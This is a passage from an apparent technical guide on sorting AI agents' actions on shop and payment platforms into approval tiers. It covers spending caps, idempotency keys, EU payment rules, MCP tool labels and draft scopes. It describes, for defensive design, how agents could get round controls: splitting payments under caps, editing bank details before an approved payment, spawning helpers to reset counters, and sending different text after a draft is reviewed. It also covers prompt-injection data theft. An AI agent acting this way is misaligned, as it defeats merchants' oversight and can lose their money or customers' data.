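Recoverable money should be subtracted from an action's cost only if the platform or the account holder can take it back without anyone else's consent. If customers repay half of wrongly refunded money on average, that average is good enough for a monthly budget. But some customers may repay everything and others nothing, so a single wrong refund can still cost the full amount.

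Draft-only submission comes before platform-confirmed execution because a yes-or-no prompt doesn't let people edit text, not because drafts are stricter. For example, a merchant who reads a clumsy reply will want to fix a sentence.

The table applies the procedure to ten actions of an invented shop platform, with a per-call limit of 50 dollars and a daily limit of 1,000 dollars. Two of the actions appear twice.

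| Request | What one wrong call could do | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Change nothing; the merchant has already let the agent read orders | Direct execution |
| Add an internal note to an order | Leave a wrong note, which another call removes | Direct execution |
| Send a shipping notice from the shop's template | Confuse one customer for a day | Limited execution, only to the customer on the order |
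| Refund 40 dollars | Lose 40 dollars | Limited execution |
| Refund 400 dollars | Lose 400 dollars | Platform-confirmed execution |
| Cut a mug's price from 20 to 19 dollars, with 30 in stock | Lose 30 dollars | Limited execution |
| Cut a sofa's price from 800 to 80 dollars, with 12 in stock | Lose 8,640 dollars | Platform-confirmed execution |
| Pay a supplier 5,000 dollars | Lose 5,000 dollars | Platform-confirmed execution |
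| Send the customer list to a marketing firm | Disclose private data | Platform-confirmed execution |
| Answer a complaint in the agent's own words | Promise or reveal something to the customer | Draft-only submission |
| File the quarterly sales-tax return | Make a false statement to the tax office | Draft-only submission |
| Change the payout bank account | Send all later income to someone else | No agent access |

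The procedure also separates actions that the simpler rules did not distinguish. Deleting the customer list needs confirmation because the loss could easily exceed 50 dollars and no API call can restore the list. If the agent writes a thank-you note in its own words, it saves the note as a draft. It can send notes based on a template, up to a set number.

In this scheme, an action never moves to a lower tier because it is frequent. If a busy shop's agent triggers eighty confirmation prompts a day, the merchant will stop reading them, but letting the agent act alone would replace poor review with none. It is better for the platform to change the action, for example by holding each payment for an hour so that someone can cancel it, or by limiting discounts to ten items at a time. Either change reduces the possible loss, so more requests may fit under the per-call limit.

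The procedure accounts for the harm from wrong decisions and for the reviewer's time, but not for the harm from delay. An invoice may fall due while the merchant is on a flight and cannot answer the approval prompt. For some actions, any delay defeats the purpose. Hsu and colleagues describe card-fraud systems that approve or decline payments within milliseconds, without a person approving each decision and with fixed rules limiting what the systems can do. A platform with such actions would have to compare the loss from a wrong decision with the loss from a late one.

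### One action in two tiers

The 40-dollar and 400-dollar refunds differ only in their arguments, the values the agent fills in. A platform that gave "issue refund" a single tier would have to either stop the small refund or let the large one through.

The recipient can matter as much as the amount. A $5,000 payment to a supplier the shop has paid every month for two years is probably correct, while the same payment to a bank account someone added yesterday fits a common pattern of fraud. A platform could reasonably allow payments to regular payees under limited execution and ask for confirmation before paying new ones.

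To choose a tier for a price change, the platform also has to look up the old price and the stock. It therefore has to apply a rule to each request, using the action, its arguments and the account's current state, instead of giving each action a fixed label.

Such a rule is harder for agents and account holders to predict. An agent that doesn't know a 60-dollar refund will wait for approval may tell the customer that the money is on its way. The platform can reduce this problem by letting the agent check in advance which tier a planned request would fall in, or by offering two operations, "refund up to 50 dollars" and "request a larger refund", each with one tier. Auth0's objection to amounts in scope names also applies to separate operations, because a platform that split every action by amount and recipient would soon have hundreds of them. An agent could also stay under a threshold by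 splitting a large payment into small ones, so the platform has to add up related calls.

### Harmless actions that combine

An agent can do harm through a series of requests that each look acceptable. Suppose it replaces the bank details in a supplier's contact record. The edit moves no money, and another call can restore the old details. A week later, the agent requests the usual payment, and the platform asks the merchant to approve $5,000 to a supplier whose name she knows. When she approves it, the money goes to a stranger's account.

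The rule for price changes has a similar gap, which can be exposed without an attacker. Marking a mug down from 20 dollars to 1 dollar with two in stock can cost the shop only 38 dollars, so the platform allows the change. If the agent then records a delivery of 400 more mugs, the possible loss rises to 7,638 dollars, although recording a delivery looks like simple bookkeeping.

A platform can catch many of these cases by identifying which actions depend on the results of others. Editing bank details should be in the same tier as the payment that uses them, and the platform should recalculate the possible loss from current prices when stock changes. Staff can do this once for each pair of related actions, though the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of actions.

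Data theft is harder to catch because almost any action can be part of a dangerous combination. A March 2026 blog post from the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that are dangerous together: reading private data, reading text that an attacker could have written, and communicating with the outside (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An agent with all three can read a hidden instruction, look up the private data and send it out. The post reports that researchers demonstrated such an attack using a calendar tool, a tool that runs code on the user's computer, and a malicious event description in Google Calendar.

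A shop's agent has all three abilities in its ordinary work, because it reads complaints, looks up orders and writes to customers. It could also expose private data without sending a message, for example by copying a customer's address into a public product description. Most classifiers would label that edit harmless and easy to undo.

One defence is for the platform to track what the agent reads. Once the agent has read both outside text and private data, the platform moves every outgoing action up to a tier that requires a person's approval. A support agent reads both within its first minute, so the stricter rule would apply nearly all the time. A narrower version would compare the outgoing text with the private data and hold it only if it contains details about someone other than the recipient. This would miss data that the agent had reworded or encoded.

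A platform also sees only the calls it receives. An agent might read a customer's address from the shop and send it out through a separate mail service, so neither company's log would contain the whole sequence. The Model Context Protocol maintainers note that users routinely combine tools from several providers in one session, so the agent's own software is often better placed to detect the combination.

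Several agents working together can also perform an action that none of them has permission for individually. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it. They recommend recording the combined action and testing the system as a whole. Under a rule in the World Economic Forum's guide, an agent acting for another agent has only the permissions that both hold. This stops an agent from gaining extra authority through another, but it would not prevent the price-and-stock mistake, because a single agent may legitimately hold both permissions.

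### Twelve action classes for banks

The closest thing to a graded list of actions is a working draft that Mike Hsu and five co-authors published for comment in September 2026. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. He and two of the co-authors are affiliated with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The draft sorts what a financial firm's agents can do into twelve classes, from actions with no side effects to ones that increase the agent's own reach. The last column of the table gives the tier that the decision procedure above would assign to a similar action on a shop platform.

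| Class and example | Reversibility, as graded by Hsu and colleagues | Tier under the procedure above |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve: search transactions | Not applicable | Direct execution |
| A2 Analyse or compute: calculate a score | Not applicable | Direct execution |
| A3 Draft for a person: write a memo | Fully reversible | Direct execution, if the draft stays in the account |
| A4 Recommend or route: suggest a decision | Fully reversible | Direct execution |
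| A5 Write internally: add a case note | Reversible | Direct execution |
| A6 Submit or commit internally: close a case | Semi-reversible | Limited execution |
| A7 Communicate externally: notify a customer | Hard to reverse | Draft-only submission, or limited execution for a template |
| A8 Transact within bounds: place a hold | Partially reversible | Limited execution |
| A9 Move funds: release a wire transfer | Irreversible | Limited or platform-confirmed execution, by amount |
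| A10 File with a regulator: submit a return | Irreversible, with legal effect | Draft-only submission |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure: alter permissions | Irreversible and risk-amplifying | No agent access |
| A12 Delegate: grant credentials to another agent | Amplifying | No agent access |

The classes are mostly ordered by reversibility. Notifying a customer is "hard to reverse" but ranks below a bounded transaction, which is "partially reversible". The ranking also accounts for consequence, and a trade or a blocked card can matter more than a letter.

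The biggest difference from the five-tier procedure is the treatment of money. The classes describe kinds of action regardless of amount, so a 40-dollar refund and a 5-million-dollar wire both fall under "move funds". Each profile lists the permitted and prohibited classes, and Hsu and colleagues put transaction caps in a separate part that lists the agent's controls. This suits their purpose, which is to let a bank state what a whole agent may do in terms a regulator can test. A platform that has to answer individual requests also needs to know the amount.

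Both gradings bar most agents from the actions in the bottom two rows, or at least rank those actions as the most serious, for a similar reason. An agent that can change permissions or hand its credentials to another agent can escape any limits on the other ten classes.

The World Economic Forum's guide sorts events more coarsely, as permitted, conditional or prohibited. Direct execution matches "permitted", no agent access matches "prohibited", and the other three tiers are all "conditional", each with different conditions. The guide recommends stricter limits for irreversible actions and leaves each organization to draw up its own lists.

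### The tool labels in the Model Context Protocol

MCP has a much smaller vocabulary. A tool's provider can attach four yes-or-no labels to it, which the protocol calls hints:

| Label | Meaning when true | Value if the provider leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, and don't just add to what exists | True |
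| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True |

The defaults are deliberately cautious, so if a provider attaches no labels, the agent's software should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties. The software can use the labels to decide when to ask the user, for example by skipping the prompt for a read-only tool and showing a warning before a destructive one.

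The labels may be false. For example, a dishonest server could label a tool read-only and have it delete the user's files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's specification, requires an agent's software to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page, tells programmers never to base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server. The current specification is dated July 28, 2026, and the project has scheduled the next version for March 30, 2027.

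During the original review, one of the protocol's creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, asked how software could use a label it cannot trust. The protocol leaves each agent's software to decide which servers to trust. According to the March post, most such software trusts any server a user has installed, but installation is weak evidence that a server's labels are true.

The warning protects agents from dishonest tool providers. A platform that enforces tiers is itself the provider, so it already knows what its actions do. It can publish the labels for agents' software to use, but they don't protect the platform. The specification separately requires servers to check inputs, control access and limit how often agents call their tools, and a platform can enforce tiers through those checks.

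Even accurate labels don't map well onto the tiers. A provider could correctly label a bank transfer as non-destructive because it adds a payment and deletes nothing, but the money may be impossible to recover. Labels are also set per tool, not per call, so a 40-dollar refund and a 400-dollar one get the same label. A Model Context Protocol interest group lists labels that change between calls as an open question and has a draft proposal for checks before a call.

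The protocol also restricts how a platform can respond to risky combinations. The platform may vary its list of available tools with the agent's authorization, so it can leave closed actions off the list for agents. But the list must not change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. If an agent has just read private data, the platform can't respond by hiding "send message". It has to refuse or hold the call when the agent makes it.

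### Evidence and disagreement

There is little evidence that gradings like these predict harm, and most of the support for them is expert judgement. The World Economic Forum based its guide on working groups, workshops and interviews. Ali and colleagues propose that developers tag every tool by reversibility and severity before testing a platform, but their own evaluation of ten platforms scored only capabilities. Hsu and colleagues also present their classes as a proposal. Stein's study measured whether people and a model agreed on which tools make payments, and found only moderate agreement. Even perfect agreement would not show that the labels predict losses.

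A platform could test its tiers directly by assigning actions to them in advance, logging every agent call for a year and comparing the harm per thousand calls in each tier. But the controls would distort the result. If people confirm every supplier payment and catch most mistakes, payments will look safe in the log, and someone could wrongly conclude that the strict tier was unnecessary. The platform would therefore also have to count the mistakes that people caught.

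Serious harm is also rare, so estimating its rate takes a lot of data. If *n* independent calls pass without a serious error, a standard statistical rule lets us be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean calls. Platforms are in a much better position to run this test than their customers. A merchant with two transfers a month would need 1,250 years to make that many calls, while a platform with 10,000 such merchants would need six weeks.

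Until someone sets limits for the tiers, careful people will continue to place the same action in different tiers. The limits are partly a matter of taste, since one merchant might accept a $50 mistake and another a $500 one. Someone classifying actions who expects merchants to approve drafts without reading them would also see little reason to make an agent's replies wait for approval.

The deepest disagreement is about how risky it is to let an agent read data. Hsu and colleagues argue that, judged by the actions alone, an agent that only reads is a lower risk than an assistant that prepares a wire transfer for one-click approval, even if the reading agent works unsupervised. They add that sensitive data can change this a lot, and their grading excludes data theft through security flaws. Someone who starts from Willison's three abilities would consider reading much riskier, because it supplies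 two of the three. For a shop's order lookups, direct execution with a cap on the number of records seems a fair compromise. A platform that holds medical files has good reason to ask for confirmation before an agent opens even one.

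## Direct and limited execution

Under direct and limited execution, no person sees a request before it takes effect, so the platform's server has to catch what problems it can between receiving the request and carrying it out. The server follows the same steps in both tiers, except that it also checks the caps under limited execution.

### What the server does with a request

Suppose an agent asks a shop platform to refund 40 dollars. The server identifies the agent and the account from the token, then checks the scopes and the merchant's own permission. Next, it looks for an earlier copy of the same request and then compares the amount with the caps. If everything passes, the server issues the refund, writes a record and returns the result.

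The server should look for an earlier copy of the request before it checks the caps. Suppose one refund uses up the day's allowance, but the reply gets lost and the agent sends the request again. If the server checks the caps first, it will refuse the repeat, and the agent will tell the merchant that the refund failed. If it finds the earlier copy first, it can return the original success response.

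Two requests can also arrive at the same moment. If the daily cap is 500 dollars and the agent has already refunded 460, either of two 40-dollar requests would fit alone. A server that reads the total, pays, and then updates the total can approve both and bring the total to 540 dollars. The server has to check the total and add the new amount in one indivisible step before it pays anything. If the refund then fails, the server subtracts the 40 dollars again. If it can't tell whether the refund failed, it should keep the 40 dollars in the total until it knows.

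The record must let someone reconstruct the action later. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which sets security rules for electronic payments, requires payment firms to log each transaction's number, times and relevant data under a unique session identifier. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud business for companies that run their own agents, also stores the state before each action. Nobody can restore the old price from a log entry that reads "price set to 2 dollars" unless the entry also includes that price.

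A refusal should state the cap, the amount left and when more becomes available. An agent that receives only "request failed" is likely to try again. A hijacked agent could also learn the limits from a detailed refusal, but it could find them by trial and error anyway.

Direct execution has no caps of this kind, though the API's ordinary request limit still applies, which mostly protects the platform's machines. The European Commission's regulation limits how often a service may collect a customer's bank data, depending on whether she is present. The service may collect it whenever she actively asks, but otherwise only four times in 24 hours, unless it and the bank agree on more with her consent. A shop platform could make the same distinction for an agent that looks up orders overnight.

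### Retries and idempotency keys

An agent that gets no reply to a request for a $40 refund can't tell whether the request or the reply got lost. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft web standard, points out that the agent also can't tell whether a retry is safe. If the agent gives up, the customer may get nothing, and if it tries again, the customer may get $80.

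An idempotency key is a unique label for one intended action. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The agent's software generates a long random string for the refund and sends it with the request. If no reply comes, it resends the request with the same string. The server stores the keys it has received, so it pays the refund once and answers the repeated request with the result of the first attempt.

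According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company saves its first reply for each idempotency key and returns it for every repeat, even if it was an error. If a repeat has the same key but different contents, Stripe rejects it. Stripe saves nothing when a request fails validation before execution starts, so the software can try again. A platform should also avoid saving refusals under a daily cap, or an agent that retries with the same key the next day will get the same refusal. Keys can expire after 24 hours, and Stripe then treats a repeat as a new request. An agent that resumes an interrupted refund job two days later therefore has to check whether the refund exists before it resends the request.

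The server can also fail halfway through an operation. According to Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, the server can safely start again if its database has undone the partial work. Otherwise it has to find where it stopped and continue from there.

Shopify made idempotency keys compulsory for refunds and certain inventory operations in version 2026-04 of its API. Shopify's *Making idempotency mandatory for inventory adjustments and refund mutations* (2025) gives financial losses from duplicates as one reason. The same version also guards against stale information. Software that changes a stock level must state the quantity it expects to find or explicitly opt out of the check, according to Shopify's *2026-04* (2026). This check matters for an agent that read the stock level ten minutes ago and doesn't know about the sales since.

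Reusing a key correctly is harder with a language model than with ordinary code. An ordinary program resends a stored request, but a model may write a new tool call after a timeout. If the software around the model attaches a new key to every tool call, the server receives two valid requests for two refunds. Shopify generally advises developers to make a new key when a page loads and after each successful operation, which suits a person clicking a button but not an agent that never loads the page. The agent's software should create the key when the agent first decides on the refund, and keep it with the order number until the outcome is clear.

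Even with the right key, the model may change the wording of the request. A note might read "mug arrived broken" the first time and "damaged mug" the second. A server that compares every field will report a mismatch, which prevents a double payment, but if the agent responds by making a new key, it will still pay twice. Jena and Dalal allow servers to compare only selected fields, and for a refund the order, amount and recipient would be enough.

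The platform can check for duplicate refunds without relying on the agent. If a second refund of the same amount arrives for the same order within an hour under a different key, the platform can ask the merchant to confirm it. By default, Shopify limits refunds to the amount the customer paid, which already stops a second full refund but would allow two 20-dollar refunds on a 60-dollar order.

### Five kinds of cap

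For limited execution, the server needs a number or list to compare each request with, and usually a counter:

| Cap | What the server stores | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per call | The maximum | Many small calls |
| Running total | The amount and time of each recent call | A loss of up to the full total, again in each new period |
| Calls per minute | A count of recent calls | A slow, steady loss |
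| Time window | A start and an end | Anything inside the window |
| Approved recipients | A list | A wrong amount to a listed recipient |

A server can track a running total that restarts at midnight with one stored number, but for a rolling 24-hour total it must store the time of each call so that it can drop the old ones. A busy platform can save work by storing hourly subtotals instead, although the 24-hour window may then be off by up to an hour.

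Servers often limit calls per minute with a token bucket, which is a balance of credits. Each call uses one credit, and the server adds credits at a steady rate up to a maximum. With a maximum of 5 and one new credit a minute, an agent can issue five refunds at once after a quiet period and then one a minute, or at most 65 in the first hour. A rate limit alone is weak protection, because an agent limited to ten 40-dollar refunds a minute could still refund 576,000 dollars a day.

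A list of approved recipients offers little protection if the agent can edit it. The European Commission's regulation lets payment firms skip their usual identity check when a customer pays someone on their trusted list, but requires the check whenever the customer creates or changes the list.

The platform also has to decide which requests count towards an agent's spending and rate limits. Refused requests should count towards the rate limit but not the spending limit. If someone cancels a payment, it is safer to keep counting it towards the spending limit, so that an agent stuck in a loop of paying and cancelling eventually reaches that limit.

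UK banks already enforce several of these caps together. Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments* describes how a customer can approve once and let a payment service take varying amounts within agreed limits. Open Banking's *VRP Payments under Sweeping Access* (2026) sets the rules for sweeping, or moving money between a customer's own accounts, such as from a current account to savings. The customer's consent must specify the payee's account, a maximum per payment, a maximum per period (from a day to a year), and either an expiry date or no end date. The bank must reject any payment that falls outside those limits or comes after the customer has withdrawn access. According to Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, nobody can change the payee's account details afterwards.

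The sweeping rules also reduce the cap in proportion to the time left when a customer joins partway through a period. If she agrees on June 16 to a cap of 500 pounds per calendar month, the cap for the rest of June is 250 pounds, because half the month is left. Without this adjustment, the service could take 500 pounds on June 30 and another 500 the next day. One consent can also combine several caps, such as 200 pounds a week within 500 pounds a month.

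A wrong sweep usually costs little because the money still belongs to the customer. The scheme therefore tests these caps less severely than payments to strangers would.

### A runaway loop

Suppose an agent misreads a shop's returns policy and starts refunding every recent order. It issues 10 refunds a minute, each for 40 dollars, and the merchant notices after 30 minutes. By then the agent has issued 300 refunds totaling 12,000 dollars.

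A cap of 50 dollars per refund doesn't reduce the loss, because each refund is only 40 dollars. Idempotency keys don't help either, since each refund is a separate intended action on a different order. A limit of two refunds a minute reduces the loss to 2,400 dollars. A daily cap of 500 dollars limits the loss to that amount, however fast the agent issues refunds. The server approves twelve refunds, totaling 480 dollars, and refuses the thirteenth after little more than a minute.

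Under a daily cap, losses can still add up until the merchant notices the fault. If she only looks at her accounts every 30 days, the same fault can cost her 480 dollars a day, or 14,400 dollars in all, which is more than she lost in the uncapped loop that she caught within half an hour. The platform should therefore notify her when an agent reaches its cap, and could suspend the agent's refunds until she responds.

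Refunds from the past few months are a reasonable guide to the cap. If the shop refunded at most 300 dollars on its busiest day, a cap of 500 dollars leaves some room. Refunds for a recall of faulty mugs could still exceed it by mid-morning. That is a good reason to require confirmation at the cap, as in the decision procedure, instead of refusing further refunds.

### Split payments and extra agents

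An agent limited to refunding 50 dollars per call can still refund 400 dollars in eight calls. This can happen without a bad motive, since a model that tries to refund 400 dollars and receives the error "maximum 50 dollars" may well interpret the error as advice to send smaller amounts.

An agent could get around a per-call cap by splitting a large refund or payment into smaller ones. The server can catch this by also applying the cap to the day's total refunds on one order or payments to one recipient. With a 50-dollar cap, once the day's refunds on an order reach 50 dollars, any further refund on it that day would need the merchant's confirmation.

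If the server keeps a separate total for each agent, three agents with daily caps of 500 dollars each can refund 1,500 dollars a day. They can refund more if an agent can start helpers with their own tokens, or if reconnecting an agent resets its count. The server should keep the main total for the account and add every agent's calls to it.

When agents share a spending cap, one faulty agent can use it up early in the day and leave nothing for the others. The platform can prevent this by also capping each agent individually, for example at 250 dollars within a shared cap of 500 dollars.

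The shared total should include every action that gives away similar value. Otherwise, an agent that has reached its refund limit can issue store credit, a gift card or a 100% discount code instead.

A platform that counts each account's refunds perfectly can still miss a theft spread across many accounts. An attacker who takes 5 dollars from each of 20,000 merchants collects 100,000 dollars without coming near any merchant's cap. To detect this, the platform has to add up refunds across accounts, such as by recipient or by the agent software that requested them. It can't count activity on other platforms, so an agent connected to a shop, a bank and a payment app has a separate allowance at each.

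### Low-value payments in EU law

EU law has combined amount and frequency in this way since 2019. Payment firms there must normally apply strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves who she is with at least two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as a phone), and a bodily feature (such as a fingerprint).

Article 16 of the European Commission's regulation lets a firm skip strong authentication for a remote electronic payment of up to 30 euros. The customer's earlier remote payments since the last strong authentication must either total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five in a row. A new strong authentication resets both the total and the count, and ties the customer's approval to the amount and payee.

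Both conditions cover only the earlier payments. Read literally, the limit on the sum therefore allows four payments of 30 euros (120 euros in total), and the limit on the number allows six (180 euros). With payments of 5 euros, the limit on the number is stricter, since it allows six payments and the limit on the sum allows 21. Contactless payments in shops have higher limits of 50 euros each and either 150 euros in earlier payments or five payments in a row.

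The September 2023 consolidated text lists two later amending regulations but shows no change to these figures. A replacement for the underlying payment law is close to adoption. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* reports that the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for December 14, 2026, and that most provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029. Zammit and Savona note that the new text clarifies the low-value exemption and requires the European Banking Authority (EBA) to update the technical standards on authentication. The 30-euro limit may therefore change. Sartor and Orban, in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect the updated standards 12 months after the law enters into force.

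A bank asked the EBA whether family members who share an account each have their own limits. In *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, the EBA answered that the limits are shared because they apply to the account holder. This supports counting a merchant's agents together. But the EBA also requires a separate count for each payment instrument, so a person with three cards has three allowances. If a platform copied this rule and counted each access token separately, a merchant's agents could together exceed her cap.

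Strong authentication checks who is paying, and the exemption allows a little fraud in return for convenience. The comparison with agents is limited because a cap on an agent must also account for mistakes by correctly identified software.

### Wider limits for a clean record

A platform can use an agent's record of work within its caps to decide whether to raise them. If an agent completes 300 refunds without an error, and the runs are independent, its error rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the 3/*n* rule. One error among the 300 increases that bound to about 1.6 percent.

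This may be enough for 40-dollar refunds, because having the merchant check them is worthwhile only if the agent's error rate is above 1 percent. For 5,000-dollar supplier payments, that threshold is one error in 25,000, and the agent would need to make about 75,000 payments without an error to show that it is below it.

Treating the 300 refunds as independent tests may overstate the evidence that the agent is reliable. If they came from ten kinds of complaint, and the agent handles all complaints of one kind the same way, they amount to about ten tests. Ten tests without an error only put the share of mishandled kinds below about 26 percent. The record also omits errors that nobody noticed. If the merchant notices only half of the agent's errors, the upper bound on the true error rate doubles from 1 percent to 2 percent.

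A clean record is a better reason to raise an agent's daily limit than to raise its limit per call. It lowers the agent's estimated error rate but not the cost of its worst mistake, and small refunds are weak evidence of how the agent would handle a 400-dollar dispute. Someone could also build up a clean record deliberately to abuse the higher limit, as some fraudsters repay small loans to qualify for a large one.

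The inference no longer holds when the model version changes, because a different system made the 300 refunds. In the AWS design, every change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools triggers a new round of tests, and one unauthorized tool call in a test with hostile inputs blocks the release. A company can do this for its own agent, but a shop platform usually can't, because the agent's maker may replace the model while the merchant's token stays the same. The platform could require makers to declare the version with each request, but it would have to trust that the declaration was true.

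Starting again from zero after each update would also be slow. An agent that handles 10 refunds a week for one merchant needs 30 weeks to complete 300, and its maker may well have updated the model by then. Pooling the refunds of 1,000 such merchants would cut this to about five hours, but the pooled record would contain little evidence of how the agent handles one shop's unusual returns policy.

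Hostile inputs are a more serious problem because an attacker chooses what the agent reads. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the agent overpay 8 times out of 10, but no customer tries it during the first 300 refunds. The agent's record stays spotless until someone posts the trick on a forum and others start using it. Processing more ordinary refunds would not have revealed the weakness. The caps should therefore stay low enough, however good the record, that the merchant can afford whatever an attacker could take before she notices.

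### Promotion and demotion

EU payment law also lets firms earn wider limits. Under a separate exemption in the European Commission's regulation, a payment firm with little fraud may skip strong authentication for larger payments that its monitoring rates as low-risk:

| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate, card payments | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 0.015% |
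| 250 euros | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The firm calculates the rate over 90 days by dividing the value of its fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments. It has to include fraud even if it later recovered the money, and auditors check the figures at least once a year. If the rate exceeds the permitted level for two consecutive quarters, the firm loses the exemption for that type and size of payment. It can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below that level.

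The AWS design applies a similar idea to individual agents but is quicker to demote. It scores each agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions and sorts agents into four levels, from read-only access to full access with checks only afterwards. An agent moves up to a level when its score has stayed more than 5 points above that level's lower boundary for all 50 actions. It drops back only when its score falls to the boundary, so small changes in the score don't move it up and down repeatedly. However, a low safety score or a detected prompt injection demotes it immediately.

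The difference in speed makes sense because a payment firm's fraud rate can rise by chance in one quarter, whereas a single obeyed prompt injection shows that the agent can be hijacked. But the 50-action window is too short for promotion to full access, since even 50 actions without an error only put the error rate below about 6 percent. AWS, which sells the services the design uses, offers the levels as a starting template and reports no measured results.

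On a shop platform, an agent should return to a stricter tier as soon as it obeys a hidden instruction, or when its maker changes its model or tools. A person should judge slower changes. The personal blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends review within 24 hours if people override the agent increasingly often, if it starts using a new kind of operation, or if similar small errors cluster. Under limited execution, nobody approves actions in advance, so the platform would have to track how many the merchant later reverses instead. A run of requests just below a cap is another reason to review the agent.

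Demotion can often be partial. An agent that misreads the returns policy can lose its refund allowance but still look up orders. An agent that has obeyed an attacker should lose every action that sends money or data out, because an attacker may use the next hidden instruction to trigger a different action. If the fault lies in a widely used model, the platform may have to demote thousands of agents at once. Their merchants would then all receive many more confirmation prompts on the same day than they could read carefully.

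Attackers can also exploit a demotion rule. In the AWS design, one match with a known injection phrase blocks the call and lowers the agent's score. If the filter scans the text of a call, an agent could trigger it by copying a customer complaint that contains such a phrase into an order note, even if the agent never followed the injected instruction. A rival could send a shop a few such complaints and push its agent back to read-only access. A platform can reduce this risk by blocking the suspicious call but demoting the agent only for what it does, such as trying to pay someone named in the complaint.

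## Draft-only submission

A cap can limit how many replies an agent sends to customers, but it doesn't check whether a reply promises something the shop can't deliver. For free text, a platform can let the agent create a draft for a person to review. The reviewer may edit the draft, then releases it, discards it or lets it expire. The tier works only if the agent cannot release the draft itself, and some widely used platforms don't prevent it from doing so.

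### The life of a draft

To create a draft in Gmail, the agent's software submits a complete email and receives an ID. According to Google's *Create and send draft emails*, this ID belongs to a container that holds the message. The message can't be edited, so each update destroys it and puts a new one in the same container. When someone sends the draft, Gmail deletes the container and creates a new message labelled as sent.

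The ID of a Gmail draft therefore doesn't identify any particular wording. If an agent replaces the text after a merchant has read it, the draft keeps its ID but contains something she hasn't read. The agent's first version also disappears when she edits it, so a platform that wants to learn how often people correct an agent has to save each version. *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow in which agents write software design documents, keeps such a history. Agents submit everything they produce as a merge request (called a pull request on GitHub), which is a proposal to change a shared set of files. The history records each change between draft and approval and which reviewer asked for it.

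A reviewer needs to see the full text of a reply to a customer, but a comparison is more useful when the agent proposes a change to an existing record. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed format for what agents store in memory, shows the reviewer the difference between the proposed entry and the current one. A merchant would notice "price: $20 → $2" sooner than a wrong price on a full product page. For agents that run computer networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) adds the conditions that must hold before the change, the checks already completed, the plan for undoing it and links to the evidence. It cautions that providing all this doesn't guarantee good approvals.

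How much a person can edit a draft varies even within one company. Revolut, a finance firm, lets business customers prepare payments as drafts. Revolut's *Payment drafts* explains that software can create a draft, change individual payments in it and delete the draft, but a person has to open it in Revolut's app and tap "Send". Drafts that arrive through Make, an automation service, give the user the same choice as a confirmation prompt, which is to approve or reject. Revolut's *Mistake in a sample draft payment on Make* says that users can't change the amount or the destination account, and that they must authorise or cancel all the transfers in a draft together.

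If the company has approval rules, sending the draft only moves the payment to "Pending review", where a designated colleague has to approve it. If nobody sends or deletes the draft, it stays a draft. This is harmless for a thank-you note, but a draft that quotes a price or a stock level needs an expiry date because either can change.

Some drafts have effects before anyone approves them. A pull request in a public repository publishes its contents at once, notifies people and often starts automated tests. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on approval systems, classes draft pull requests as "shared reversible" and recommends notifying people about them. If an agent copies a customer's address into a public pull request, rejecting the request later doesn't undo the leak.

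### Drafting and sending under one scope

| Platform | What software needs to create a draft | What it needs to release the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | `gmail.compose` or a broader scope | The same scope |
| Outlook | `Mail.ReadWrite` | `Mail.Send` |
| Revolut Business | `WRITE` | A person, who sends it in the app |

Gmail has no scope for drafting alone. Google describes the `gmail.compose` scope as "Manage drafts and send emails", so a merchant who wants an agent only to draft replies has to trust its maker to leave out the send function, because Gmail does not enforce that limit. The request that sends a draft can also carry a new message, so an agent could wait for her to review one text and then send another.

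When Google vets apps, it rates `gmail.compose` as "restricted", its strictest category, and `gmail.send` only as "sensitive". The ratings mostly reflect how much user data a scope exposes, so an app that can send mail but not manage drafts gets the lighter review.

Creating an Outlook draft requires `Mail.ReadWrite`, and Microsoft lists `Mail.Send` as the permission for sending an existing draft. An agent with only `Mail.ReadWrite` can therefore create drafts but not send them.

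Revolut also separates drafting from paying, but its drafting scope covers more than drafts. According to Revolut's *Business API*, `WRITE` lets software issue payment drafts and update counterparties, the stored records of the people and firms a business pays. Initiating a transaction requires `PAY`. An agent with `WRITE` might be able to switch a supplier's bank details, as described earlier. It can also change drafts that a user wrote in the app. If she saves one on Friday and sends it on Monday, she may be sending the agent's version. A platform could prevent this by locking a draft once a person has worked on it, or by marking what changed since she last opened it.

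Advertising platforms commonly let software create a campaign in a paused state, in which it shows no advertisements and costs nothing. Software that can create campaigns can generally also activate them by changing one status field. For a paused campaign to be a true draft, the platform would have to let only people change its status from "paused" to "active".

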